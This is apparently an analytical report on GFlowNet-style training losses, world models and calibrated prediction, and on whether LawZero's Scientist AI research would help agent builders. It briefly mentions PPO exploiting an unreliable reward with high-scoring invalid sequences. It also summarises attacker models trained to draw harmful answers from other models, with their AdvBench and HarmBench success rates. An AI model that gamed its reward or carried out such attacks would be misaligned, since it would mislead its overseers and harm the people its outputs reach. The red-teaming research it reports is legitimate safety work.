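Hu and colleagues tested GFlowNet training on a task that involved simple tool use. A 6-billion-parameter language model was given addition and subtraction problems and a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so it had to break each problem into steps. The training data included 50 worked examples and 1,000 problems with answers, all with three or four numbers. On new problems with four numbers, the model got 75% right after GFlowNet training, 20% after ordinary training on worked examples and 14% after PPO. On problems with five numbers, longer than any in training, the figures were 41%, 13% and 6%.

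PPO did badly partly because the reward was unreliable. The reward was the probability that the original language model gave to the reasoning and the answer together, and PPO found sequences that scored highly but were not valid calculator commands. Developers can avoid this in arithmetic by checking the answer, so the experiment probably overstates the advantage of amortized inference over reinforcement learning with a good reward.

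An agent that relies on a predictor usually has unreliable scores to work with, though. In the earlier example of a predictor that overrates one bad plan in 100, an agent that picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans succeeded only 2% of the time. If it chose plans with probability proportional to their scores, it would succeed 56% of the time, however many plans there were. Squaring the scores first, which favors high scores more strongly, would raise this to 73%. Proportional choice lowers the success rate when the predictor is perfect, because the agent sometimes picks a low-scoring plan, but it keeps a few overrated plans from dominating the agent's choices. A method designed to keep several theories under consideration could also protect an agent from its predictor's mistakes.

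*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman et al., 2025) used the loss to make training faster. The team, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Mila and other institutions, again included Bengio. In on-policy training, the processors that update the model have to wait for others to finish generating responses. The team instead had most processors generate responses continuously and store them in a shared buffer, while one processor trained the model on a mixture of recent and high-scoring responses. This is especially useful for training agents, because their tasks can take anywhere from a minute to an hour.

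On grade-school math problems, with a model of about a billion parameters, the system trained nearly 50 times as fast as the only method with comparable accuracy. A fairer comparison is with another asynchronous method. The system was 1.5 times as fast as that method and 1.8% more accurate. On a Reddit summarization task, it was about five times as fast as asynchronous competitors.

Some of the other gains came from using more hardware. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a model to find prompts that make another model produce harmful text. When both models came from the Llama family, training time fell from 37.4 hours to 5.7, but the training used eight processors instead of one, so total processor time rose from about 37 hours to 46. A company with plenty of processors may still prefer the shorter wait.

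Using old data also has limits in practice. In the summarization task, the trained model's summaries won 82% of comparisons when half of the sampling favored recent responses, but only 67% when 40% of it did. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that recent data works best, but that the method can handle a reasonable amount of older data.

### From 7 billion to 235 billion parameters

The next two papers apply trajectory balance to larger reasoning models, and neither lists LawZero or Mila as an affiliation. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the method with PPO and GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each problem and rewards those that do better than the others. On six math benchmarks, a model with 32 billion parameters averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL's lead was only 3 to 4 points.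 A separate 7-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 1,549 on the programming contest site Codeforces with FlowRL, against 1,403 with PPO and 1,314 with GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues attribute these gains to diversity. A language model judge rated FlowRL's solutions as much more varied than those of the other methods. This variety would help an agent that generates many plans and picks the best, since similar plans leave it little to choose from. But if variety were the main benefit, FlowRL's lead should probably have been larger when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, and it wasn't. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, FlowRL led PPO by 2.3 points on the average attempt and by 1.8 points on the best of 16.

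*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt the explanation. FlowRL uses a small network to learn log Z. Replacing that network's output with random numbers slightly raised average math accuracy, from 35.6% to 36.2%. This is roughly what the gradient calculation predicts for a model that learns mostly from fresh responses. The small network also made training unstable, and the size of the updates exploded in 55 of 421 steps.

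Liu and colleagues then removed the network and estimated log Z by averaging over the group of responses that GRPO would generate anyway. They also limited (clipped) the effect of responses with unusually large errors. The table shows average accuracy on the same six math benchmarks. The two larger models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
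|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 74.5% | 75.8% | Training failed | 78.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 81.3% | 82.4% | Training failed | 83.4% |

GFlowRL's advantage over GRPO falls from 8.4 points to about one as model size increases. The larger models started with much higher scores, so they had less room to improve. The largest also had only 30 training steps with GFlowRL, compared with 100 with GRPO, so the true advantage at that size could be greater. Still, a company that trains leading models would learn from these results that the method works at scale and that the benefit may be modest.

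Much of the improvement over FlowRL came from the clipping. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.0%, 1.4 points above FlowRL, and clipping added another 3.9 points. Liu and colleagues modeled the clipping on similar limits in PPO and related algorithms, so a large part of what made the GFlowNet method work came from reinforcement learning.

The most agent-like system in these experiments is an attacker trained with GFlowRL to get harmful answers out of other models over several turns of conversation. It has a goal and must respond to what the other model writes. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, it succeeded on the first attempt 82.5% of the time on average, against 80.1% for the best earlier method. On the similar HarmBench, the figures were 79.5% and 75.0%. FlowRL's training failed on this task, where rewards are rarer and noisier than in math. Rewards are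 often rare in longer agent tasks too, but Liu and colleagues did not test GFlowRL on web browsing or large software projects.

*f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) generalizes the loss into a family of losses for training language models on both new and older responses.

### What Moonshot AI uses

At least one leading developer had already published a loss of the same form. In January 2025, two months before *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described how it trained a reasoning model. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, minimize a squared error that, in the notation used here, is:

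(reward − β log Z − β log [P(y | x) / P_old(y | x)])²

P_old is the model from the previous round of training. Dividing everything inside the brackets by β and reversing the signs gives the trajectory balance loss, with P_old as the reference model.

In their derivation, Moonshot's researchers credit policy mirror descent, a reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in rounds and penalizes large changes from one round to the next. They also credit the 2017 work on path consistency, which predates GFlowNets by four years. This suggests that they reached the loss through reinforcement learning, although they may also have read the GFlowNet papers. A reader on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, complained that the paper should have cited another line of work, on learning from preferences, with a nearly identical loss. Researchers seem to keep arriving at this formula from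 different starting points, so agent builders would probably have had it without GFlowNets.

Moonshot's training has a different effect from a GFlowNet's because the reference model changes between rounds. In the example with a 20% success rate and β at 0.5, the first round would raise the rate to 65%. With that model as the new reference, the second would raise it to 93% and the third to 99%, so repeated matching comes close to maximizing reward. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues list Moonshot's method among the reward-maximizing ones they want to improve on, even though each round uses a loss of the same form as theirs.

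Moonshot later trained K2, a model built for agentic tasks, with the same policy optimization method as k1.5, according to a summary of the company's report *Kimi K2*. A method mathematically related to the Scientist AI's inference method has therefore helped to train a widely known agentic model, though this apparently did not depend on research into non-agentic AI.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, introduced GRPO, which in its original form maximizes reward with a KL penalty, so it has the kind of optimum described above but uses a different loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their current models, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them uses trajectory balance. GFlowNet research clearly influenced the Microsoft and Shanghai teams, which both built directly on GFlowNets and adapted the loss from earlier papers that Bengio coauthored.

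### Trained policies inside the Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Scientist AI's probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental design, so that scientific discovery would not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. The system would still have to propose experiments as well as judge them, and a network trained to propose them is a policy.

A standard score for an experiment is its expected information gain, or how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose two theories are equally plausible. In one experiment, the first theory predicts a positive result with 90% probability and the second with 10%. The expected gain is about 0.53 bits, where one bit would settle the question. In another experiment, the theories predict 60% and 40%, and the gain is only about 0.03 bits. A GFlowNet that used these gains as scores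 would propose the first experiment about 95% of the time.

The generator can learn from scores that the predictor computes in advance, without any reward for what happens in the laboratory, so it could satisfy the rule that training must not reward consequences in the world. It would still have a preference for informative experiments, but a limited one that its developers chose openly.

An agent builder could keep the same training procedure but score each action by the probability that it achieves the user's goal instead of by information gain. The network would then learn to propose actions that work, and running it would take much less compute than running the loop that queries a predictor about every option.

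The change is simple, but it gives agent builders little that is new, because they already train policies against scores from learned models. Companies do this when they use a model of human preferences to train a chatbot. LawZero's scores would be more valuable to agent builders than the change if its predictor turned out to be more reliable than the models they use now.

The Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in the 2026 design, is also a trained generator. Bengio and colleagues call it a learned amortized proposal model and cite Hu and colleagues' work on chains of thought as a parallel. It may be more useful to agent builders than an experiment generator, because proposing helpful steps toward an answer is close to what reasoning models already do. A better way to train the Explainer could carry over to reasoning models with few changes.

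### What has and has not scaled

When the 2025 paper came out, nobody had tried the Scientist AI's inference methods on anything near the scale of a leading model. GFlowRL has since shown that a GFlowNet-style loss can train a very large model, but it did so by rewarding correct answers to math problems. The Scientist AI requires a model to sample theories according to how well they explain a body of data, which GFlowRL did not test.

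That is a harder test because the sampler has to produce theories in the right proportions. If a theory deserves a weight of 25% and the sampler produces it 2% of the time, the system will underestimate any danger that only this theory predicts. A math model can get the proportions badly wrong and still improve, as long as it writes more correct solutions. Liu and colleagues checked the proportions on an artificial problem with three separate clusters of good answers. After 500 steps, FlowRL's samples were spread almost evenly over the whole space and missed the clusters, although the same method had raised math scores. They proved which distribution would satisfy GFlowRL's equations, setting aside the adjustment for length, but they did not prove that training will reach it.

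Hu and colleagues also noted that their method improves a model's use of its knowledge without adding to it, so false beliefs and poor calibration remain. For the Scientist AI, this means that even a good sampler will give unreliable answers if the probabilities it samples from are wrong. An agent builder with a reliable external check, such as a set of software tests, can partly avoid this problem by rewarding outputs that pass. The method has therefore been easier to use for making models more capable than for weighing theories honestly, which is LawZero's goal for it.

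## World models as planning components

Many agent builders already develop world models, some as their main line of research. If LawZero found a better way to learn such models, it would not have to convince these builders that world models matter, but its method would have to suit their agents. Most of these agents plan with compressed images, video or text, while the Scientist AI's world model consists of natural-language statements that are true or false.

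Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. A planner needs a model that predicts what follows from an action in a given situation, but the model does not have to capture everything about the environment.

### Planning step by step

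The website scaffold described earlier queried its predictor about the final goal and nothing in between. Model-based planning also simulates what happens along the way. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which describes a video model from Meta, gives a clear example, in which a robot arm has to pick up a cup:

1. Encode the situation. A neural network compresses the current camera image into a grid of numbers. It does the same for a picture of the goal, which shows the cup in the gripper.
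2. Propose actions. The planner draws several hundred random movements, or sequences of movements.
3. Simulate them. The world model predicts the grid of numbers that each one would lead to.
4. Score the results. The planner measures how far each predicted grid is from the goal grid. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones close to them, and repeats this about ten times.
5. Act and replan. The robot carries out only the first movement of the best sequence. It then takes a new picture and starts again.

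Meta's researchers tested this in two labs that did not appear in the training data. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained to imitate human operators, succeeded in 15% and 10%. There were only ten trials per task in each lab, but the differences are large.

The world model first learned to fill in missing parts of more than a million hours of ordinary video, a task that involved no robot and no goal. It then learned the effects of the arm's movements from less than 62 hours of robot video, without labels for what the operators were trying to do or whether they succeeded. Most of what the planner used therefore came from learning to predict video.

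For the pick-and-place tasks, people also gave the planner two extra pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner looked only one step ahead in the timed trials, so it depended on these pictures for much of the long-range planning. Each step took 16 seconds to compute. When the researchers tried Cosmos, a world model that generates full video, each step took four minutes, and it never completed a pick-and-place task.

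### Training a policy inside the model

Developers can also use a world model to train an agent's policy. The policy tries actions in simulation and learns from the simulated results, and the finished agent can then act without simulating anything. This is useful for robots, because a half-trained robot can damage itself or its surroundings.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft without playing the real game during training. Finding one takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. They first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play to predict the next image from earlier images and actions. Next, they trained it to predict the players' actions and whether a task had succeeded. Finally, they used reinforcement learning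 to train the policy inside the world model, rewarding it for simulated success.

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long test games. It made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before a diamond, in 29%. An agent built from Gemma 3, which Google had trained on far more text and images, made one in 11%. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of Dreamer had found diamonds without any human recordings, but it learned over as many as 100 million steps in the real game.

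The last stage of Dreamer 4's training, reinforcement learning, matters for the objection because it left the main network unchanged. Hafner and colleagues updated only the small attached networks that choose actions and estimate future reward. By then the main network had learned to imitate players as well as predict images, so it was no longer a pure predictor, but it had begun as one and made up most of the agent.

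### How model errors become agent errors

If each simulated step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 100-step simulation has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of being right throughout. If each step has a 99.9% chance, that rises to about 90%. A small improvement in one-step accuracy can therefore make long plans far more reliable.

An agent can do well without a perfect simulation, though, so it is more useful to ask how much reward the errors could cost. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, answers this. It assumes that an agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value V of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The lemma compares V with V̂, the value that the same policy would have if the world model were correct:

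|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

- γ is the discount factor, which is slightly below 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its full amount. If γ is 0.99, the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead, and the highest possible value is 100.
- ε_R is the model's largest error in predicting the reward of a step.
- ε_T is its largest error in predicting the next state, summed over all possible next states. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong states, ε_T is 0.02, because the right states also have 1% too little.

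The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so an agent that looks twice as far ahead may suffer four times the error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula exaggerates. It lets the model misplace a further share of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They proved a tighter bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

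This applies to a fixed policy. If an agent instead picks the policy with the highest value in the model, that policy can fall short of the best possible one by up to twice as much. The table illustrates this for γ = 0.99 and a model that predicts rewards perfectly.

| Probability misplaced at each step | Original bound on the value error | Tight bound | Most value the agent can lose, out of 100 |
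|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 | 100 |
| 1% | 99.0 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If the model misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step, the agent is guaranteed to lose at most 18 points over this horizon, but if it misplaces 1%, almost nothing is guaranteed.

These bounds describe the worst case. To show that no tighter bound is possible, Lobel and Parr constructed an example in which a machine earns a reward at every step forever, but the model wrongly predicts a small chance at each step that the machine will break for good. Every error is in the same direction, lowers the predicted reward as much as possible and is never corrected. Real errors often cancel out or concern things that don't affect the reward. An agent that replans after each step also starts every simulation from a fresh observation, so it may need only five accurate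 steps at a time instead of 100.

In another respect, the lemma makes the models that developers actually have look better than they are, because ε_T is the largest error in any situation, whereas developers usually measure the average error on recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the lemma that uses the average error but adds a term for how much the agent's behavior differs from the recorded behavior. This term becomes large when a planner discovers a new strategy. This is the problem of overrated plans again, since a wide search leads the agent to situations where nobody has checked the model.

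*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that, because the bound is already tight, improvements must come from how developers train the model rather than from better mathematics about its errors. LawZero is working on a new training method, which could give planners this kind of improvement if it succeeds.

### Whether capable agents need world models

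Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind support the objection's premise that good agents need knowledge of how the world works. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that must cope with changes in their environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients, so good decisions require knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

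The theorem is that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions after each of a large set of changes to its environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer the decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any goal that depends on the variables in it.

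The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must know what has changed, be able to cope with changes to every variable that matters, and make a single decision that does not affect the facts on which its score depends. This describes diagnosing a patient but not treating one. The theorem therefore covers forecasters better than agents that act on the world, although Richens and Everitt expect to be able to extend it.

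Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with agents that do act. Their agent receives goals that consist of up to n subgoals in a row. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often. They proved that its choices reveal the probability P that a given action leads to a given next state, with an error of at most:

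√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.5. If the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, an observer can work out P to within 0.10. With 10,001 subgoals, the observer can work it out to within 0.01. So an agent that often fails must still have accurate knowledge if it can handle very long tasks.

The proof gives the agent two ways to succeed and makes it commit to one at the start. For example, the agent might have to choose between succeeding if a machine starts more than seven times in ten attempts and succeeding if it starts seven times or fewer. A competent agent picks the likelier option. An observer can estimate roughly how likely the machine is to start by varying the threshold of seven and seeing where the agent switches.

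This theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, in an environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption of full observability and extends the result to less general agents. The theorem does not cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without revealing anything about these probabilities. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

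Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem shows that the information in a world model must be somewhere in the agent's policy, but not that the agent needs a separate world model or plans with one. Ordinary training can put the information there without anyone intending it, and today's language agents probably acquired much of theirs this way. The theorems therefore imply a demand for knowledge of how the world works, but not necessarily for LawZero's method, which would have to supply that knowledge more cheaply or accurately than existing training does.

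Richens and colleagues also propose extracting world models from capable agents and using them for safety, and they mention the Scientist AI among the proposals that depend on accurate models. If extraction worked at scale, progress on agents could help safety researchers.

### World models for agents that use software

Language agents often work with websites, terminals and other software, where a world model can make its predictions in text. Simulating actions first is useful because a wrong click may be hard to undo. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), an agent looking for a disk on a shopping site can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. A language model describes what would probably happen after each action, and the agent scores the descriptions and takes the most promising action.

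Early gains from planning with world models were modest. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports that adding a small world model (8 billion parameters) raised an agent's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, from 12.8% to 16.6%. With a weaker model choosing the actions, the rate rose from 9.4% to 13.5%.

More recent work uses language models mainly to train agents. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate the responses of software tools, so that agents could train without the real tools. For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained two models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, to predict what an agent would see after each action in seven settings, including web browsers, Android phones and software projects. The training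 data included more than 10 million records of interactions with real environments.

The team could then create situations that are rare in real life. For example, they instructed the model to simulate a computer with only two gigabytes of free disk space, so that installing a large software package failed halfway. They also had it simulate a search tool that withheld the answer, so the agent had to keep looking. Agents that practiced in these controlled simulations improved more than agents trained only in real environments.

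In a second experiment, the Qwen team trained a model to predict environments before training it to act in them. The prediction stage improved its results across seven agent benchmarks. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. In that study, training rewarded a language model when its prediction of the next situation was close in meaning to what happened. The model became better at household and customer-service tasks, although the training never rewarded it for completing one.

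These two results are the most direct evidence in this area for the objection. Developers rewarded accurate prediction, roughly as LawZero wants to do, and this produced better agents. But the developers did not get the idea from LawZero. The Qwen team justifies its work partly by citing Richens and colleagues and a long line of research on agents that learn world models.

### Video worlds and the companies behind them

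Google DeepMind has combined SIMA 2, a game-playing agent, with Genie 3, a world model that generates video. SIMA 2 is a version of the company's Gemini model that acts through a keyboard and mouse, and Genie 3 produces scenes that respond to those actions. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent practiced tasks in generated city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more out of 100. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practiced. The researchers call this a preliminary example. A Gemini model scored the attempts used for training, so part of the gain may reflect what that model rewards.

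The same work supports Wiblin's point that a model can contain a lot of knowledge and still be a poor agent. Without training on game actions, Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the tasks in ten game environments, even after considerable work on its instructions. The smaller Gemini model that the researchers used to build SIMA 2 completed 3.2%. After training on recorded gameplay and with reinforcement learning, SIMA 2 came close to human performance in those environments.

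Some groups have made world models the center of their plans for agents. The best known is AMI Labs, whose executive chairman, Yann LeCun, was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years. LeCun regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to build world models instead, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion, several times LawZero's. LeCun helped develop the V-JEPA models at Meta, and other researchers are already building on them. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), for instance, bases robot policies on their compressed states.

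LeCun does not share LawZero's worries, and is quoted to that effect in the headline of an interview by Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. If LawZero held back its research, AMI Labs would therefore probably not change what it does. *All the world's a robot-staging ground* (ABC News, 2026) describes a wave of other entrepreneurs turning to world models for robots.

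### What LawZero's approach could add

So much work is already under way that LawZero would have to contribute something these models lack. Its planned model differs from them in three main ways: it represents causes explicitly, considers several theories at once, and should need less data.

Existing world models contain some causal knowledge because they learn from actions and their results. Developers also guard against certain causal mistakes. In recordings of Minecraft, for example, players who are looking for diamonds find more of them. A model that could see the player's task might learn that having the task makes diamonds appear. Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer 4 so that the task can influence the policy's choices but not the world model's predictions, which depend only on what the player does.

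The Scientist AI's world model would go further by generating theories that each list some statements about the world and specify which of them directly cause which others. This should help an agent avoid mistakes like the earlier one about server restarts.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue many different goals in an unchanging environment without knowing how variables that change at the same moment affect each other, but it needs that knowledge to adapt when the environment changes. The theorems therefore suggest that representing causes explicitly would do little for an agent that plays one video game, and more for one that has to work in many companies whose systems keep changing.

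The second difference, considering several theories at once, could help keep a planner from exploiting the model's errors. Agent builders already have simple defenses against this. Meta's researchers limit each robot movement to about 13 centimeters, because larger ones were rare in the training data. Dreamer 4's training penalizes the policy for moving too far from what human players would do. Both methods restrict unusual actions, including ones that would work. A model that compared many theories could in principle do better, because the agent could take an unusual action whenever all the plausible theories predicted success.

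No one has shown that this works in a large world model. It would also require more computation, because the planner would have to simulate each plan under several theories. With ten theories, the 16 seconds that Meta's robot takes for each step would become almost three minutes, unless the developers used amortized inference.

### The argument that models need less data

The third difference rests on the argument, illustrated earlier with Go, that rules are simpler than good answers. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues also applies this argument to physics. The basic laws are short, so a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them. Predicting the properties of a large molecule from those laws is far harder and takes large neural networks or simulations that need a lot of computing power. But a developer who has the laws can generate training data for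 those networks without more experiments. The amount of real data needed would then depend on the length of the theory, and computing power would become the main limit.

The length of a theory sets a rough minimum on the number of experiments needed to identify it. An experiment with a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, so picking out one theory from all those that are 1,000 bits long takes at least 1,000 such experiments, but it need not take millions. By contrast, a network that learns only from examples of questions and answers may need examples from every kind of situation it will face.

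The Go example is limited because programmers gave AlphaGo the rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods lead the field in games and simulations where the rules are known, but have generally been less successful where a system has to learn them. Short theories can also be very hard to find. The paper compares the search to looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter, which shows the searcher's current height but not where the next mountain is. Saving data this way could require much more computing.

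The argument is also stronger for scientific laws than for the details of everyday life. No short theory predicts which menu on an airline's website contains the refund form. An agent that books travel needs thousands of facts like this, and it has to look them up or learn them one at a time. A system that learned physics from little data might have no similar advantage with websites.

Current world models already reduce the need for some kinds of data. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on 2,541 hours of gameplay video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. On two measures of image quality, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full set of actions provided. This suggests that a model can learn mostly from ordinary video, which is plentiful, and needs only a little data that records people's actions.

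The comparison with VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent from OpenAI, is less convincing because some of Dreamer 4's data efficiency came from better data. Dreamer 4 did much better with a hundredth of the data, but VPT learned from YouTube videos with player actions inferred by another model. A simple imitation policy trained on the recordings' true actions also beat VPT, without any world model.

If LawZero's method reduced the need for data, the builders of robots and laboratory agents would probably gain most, because real experience is slow and expensive for them to collect. Companies that train coding agents would gain less, because they can run tests on a computer millions of times. Nobody has yet published the evidence needed to assess the method, a comparison between a Scientist AI world model and existing world models trained on the same data.

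### How well statements fit existing planners

Text descriptions are of little use in planning a robot arm's movements, which depends on positions and shapes that would be tedious to put into words. V-JEPA 2 records these details in about 360,000 numbers per camera image. To choose one movement, a planner using V-JEPA 2 simulates 8,000 outcomes in 16 seconds on one graphics card, or 500 a second. A large predictor that had to read a description of the scene and judge statements such as "the gripper will close around the rim of the cup" would be far too slow to replace V-JEPA 2.

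Text is a better match, but a simulator still differs from a predictor of statements. An agent practicing in a simulated terminal has to read what the terminal displays. Qwen-AgentWorld generates that text in full, including any error messages, whereas the Scientist AI would return a probability for a statement such as "the installation will fail". A developer could in principle generate the display with the word-by-word method described earlier, but this would take many queries for something an ordinary language model already does well.

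A predictor of statements has an advantage over a simulator when an agent needs to judge a long plan. For a plan with 100 steps, a simulator has to predict every step, and errors can build up along the way. A predictor of statements can estimate directly whether the plan will succeed. That estimate may still be wrong, but it does not depend on 100 separate predictions. Dreamer 4 has a narrower form of this ability, a small network that estimates future reward beyond the end of each simulation. This network works only for the tasks it was trained on, whereas the Scientist AI should accept any goal that can be put into words. Meta's planner needs a picture of each goal, and its researchers list support for goals in ordinary language as future work.

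The two kinds of model could therefore work together, with a predictor of statements used to choose among broad plans and a faster model used to work out the movements. *SIMA 2* describes a similar division of labor, in which a larger Gemini model periodically processes recent video and generates the agent's next instruction. But that example also shows that language models can already do the higher-level planning. LawZero's predictor would improve such an agent only if its forecasts were better than a language model's.

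The closest match may be in AI research. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes research ideas and another predicts how the experiments would turn out. The second is a language model that learns from records of earlier experiments without any change to its weights. To keep its forecasts accurate, the system runs a few of the top-rated experiments and adds the results to the records, which also helps to catch ideas that the model has overrated. The Scientist AI is supposed to judge claims of this kind, such as "this change will raise the test score". If LawZero's predictor were more accurate, a developer could use it in place of the second model with few other changes, which would improve an agent that helps to build better AI.

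## Calibrated probabilities in agents

An agent choosing among several plans may only need a predictor that ranks them correctly. The probabilities themselves matter when the agent has to weigh an action's benefits against its drawbacks, for instance when it decides whether to check its work, ask a person for help or give up. LawZero wants calibrated probabilities for safety, but they could also make agents more useful. How much they would help depends on what agents lack now and whether agent builders can get calibration elsewhere.

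### Measuring calibration

Suppose a predictor judges 100 plans. Of the 50 easy ones, 45 would succeed, and of the 50 hard ones, 15 would. The table compares three possible predictors.

| Predictor | Forecast for easy plans | Forecast for hard plans | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Informative and calibrated | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.15 |
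| Informative but overconfident | 100% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.175 |

To find the calibration error, researchers group similar forecasts, compare each group's average forecast with the share that came true, and average the gaps. The overconfident predictor is 10 points too high on the easy plans and 20 points too low on the hard ones, so its error is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The uninformative predictor has no calibration error, but it has the worst Brier score because it does not distinguish easy plans from hard ones.

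The Brier score is the average squared calibration error plus a term called refinement. Refinement is the average of s(1 − s), where s is the share of successes in each group, and it is small when the predictor separates successes from failures. The overconfident predictor's score is 0.025 + 0.15, and the uninformative one's is 0 + 0.24.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest probability gets the best expected score. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is:

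p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q equals p. For an event with a 70% chance, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 100% has 0.30. Many natural-looking rules don't favor the honest forecast. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, the average penalty would be 0.42 for the honest forecast and only 0.30 for the forecast of 100%.

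### One decision with costs

An agent has copied a company's customer records to a new database and must decide whether to check the copy before deleting the old one. Losing records would cost $10,000. A full comparison of the two databases costs $200 and would reveal any missing records, which the agent could then copy again for free. If p is the probability that the copy is complete, deleting without a check has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $10,000. This is more than $200 when p is below 98%, so the agent should run the check only then.

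Suppose half of these copies have a 99.8% chance of being complete and the other half have only a 94% chance. An agent that knows which is which checks only the second kind, and its average cost is $110 per copy. An agent that gives every copy the overall average of 96.9% is well calibrated, but it checks every copy and pays $200 each time. An overconfident agent that rates every copy above 98% never checks, and loses an average of $310 per copy.

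The middle agent does no better than a rule of always checking. Calibration prevents expensive mistakes here, but the agent saves money only if it can also tell good copies from bad ones.

Other decisions work the same way. Asking a person for help is a check that takes the person's time, and gathering information is worthwhile if the result could improve the decision enough to justify the effort. An agent that can spend $1 of computing on another attempt at a task worth $20 should keep trying as long as the next attempt has more than a 5% chance of success. If storage is cheap, an agent can also abstain by leaving the old database in place.

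Calibration affects the choice between plans with different payoffs. A plan that earns $100 with 60% probability is better on average than one that earns $70 with 80% probability, but it is worse if its true probability of success is 50%.

### Training models to state their uncertainty

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a lucky guess then earns as much as real knowledge, and a wrong guess costs no more than admitting ignorance. They had a model state a confidence q along with each answer, and changed the reward to:

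c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one with zero confidence earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right and the stated confidence is also p, the average reward is p², so answers that are more likely to be right still earn more.

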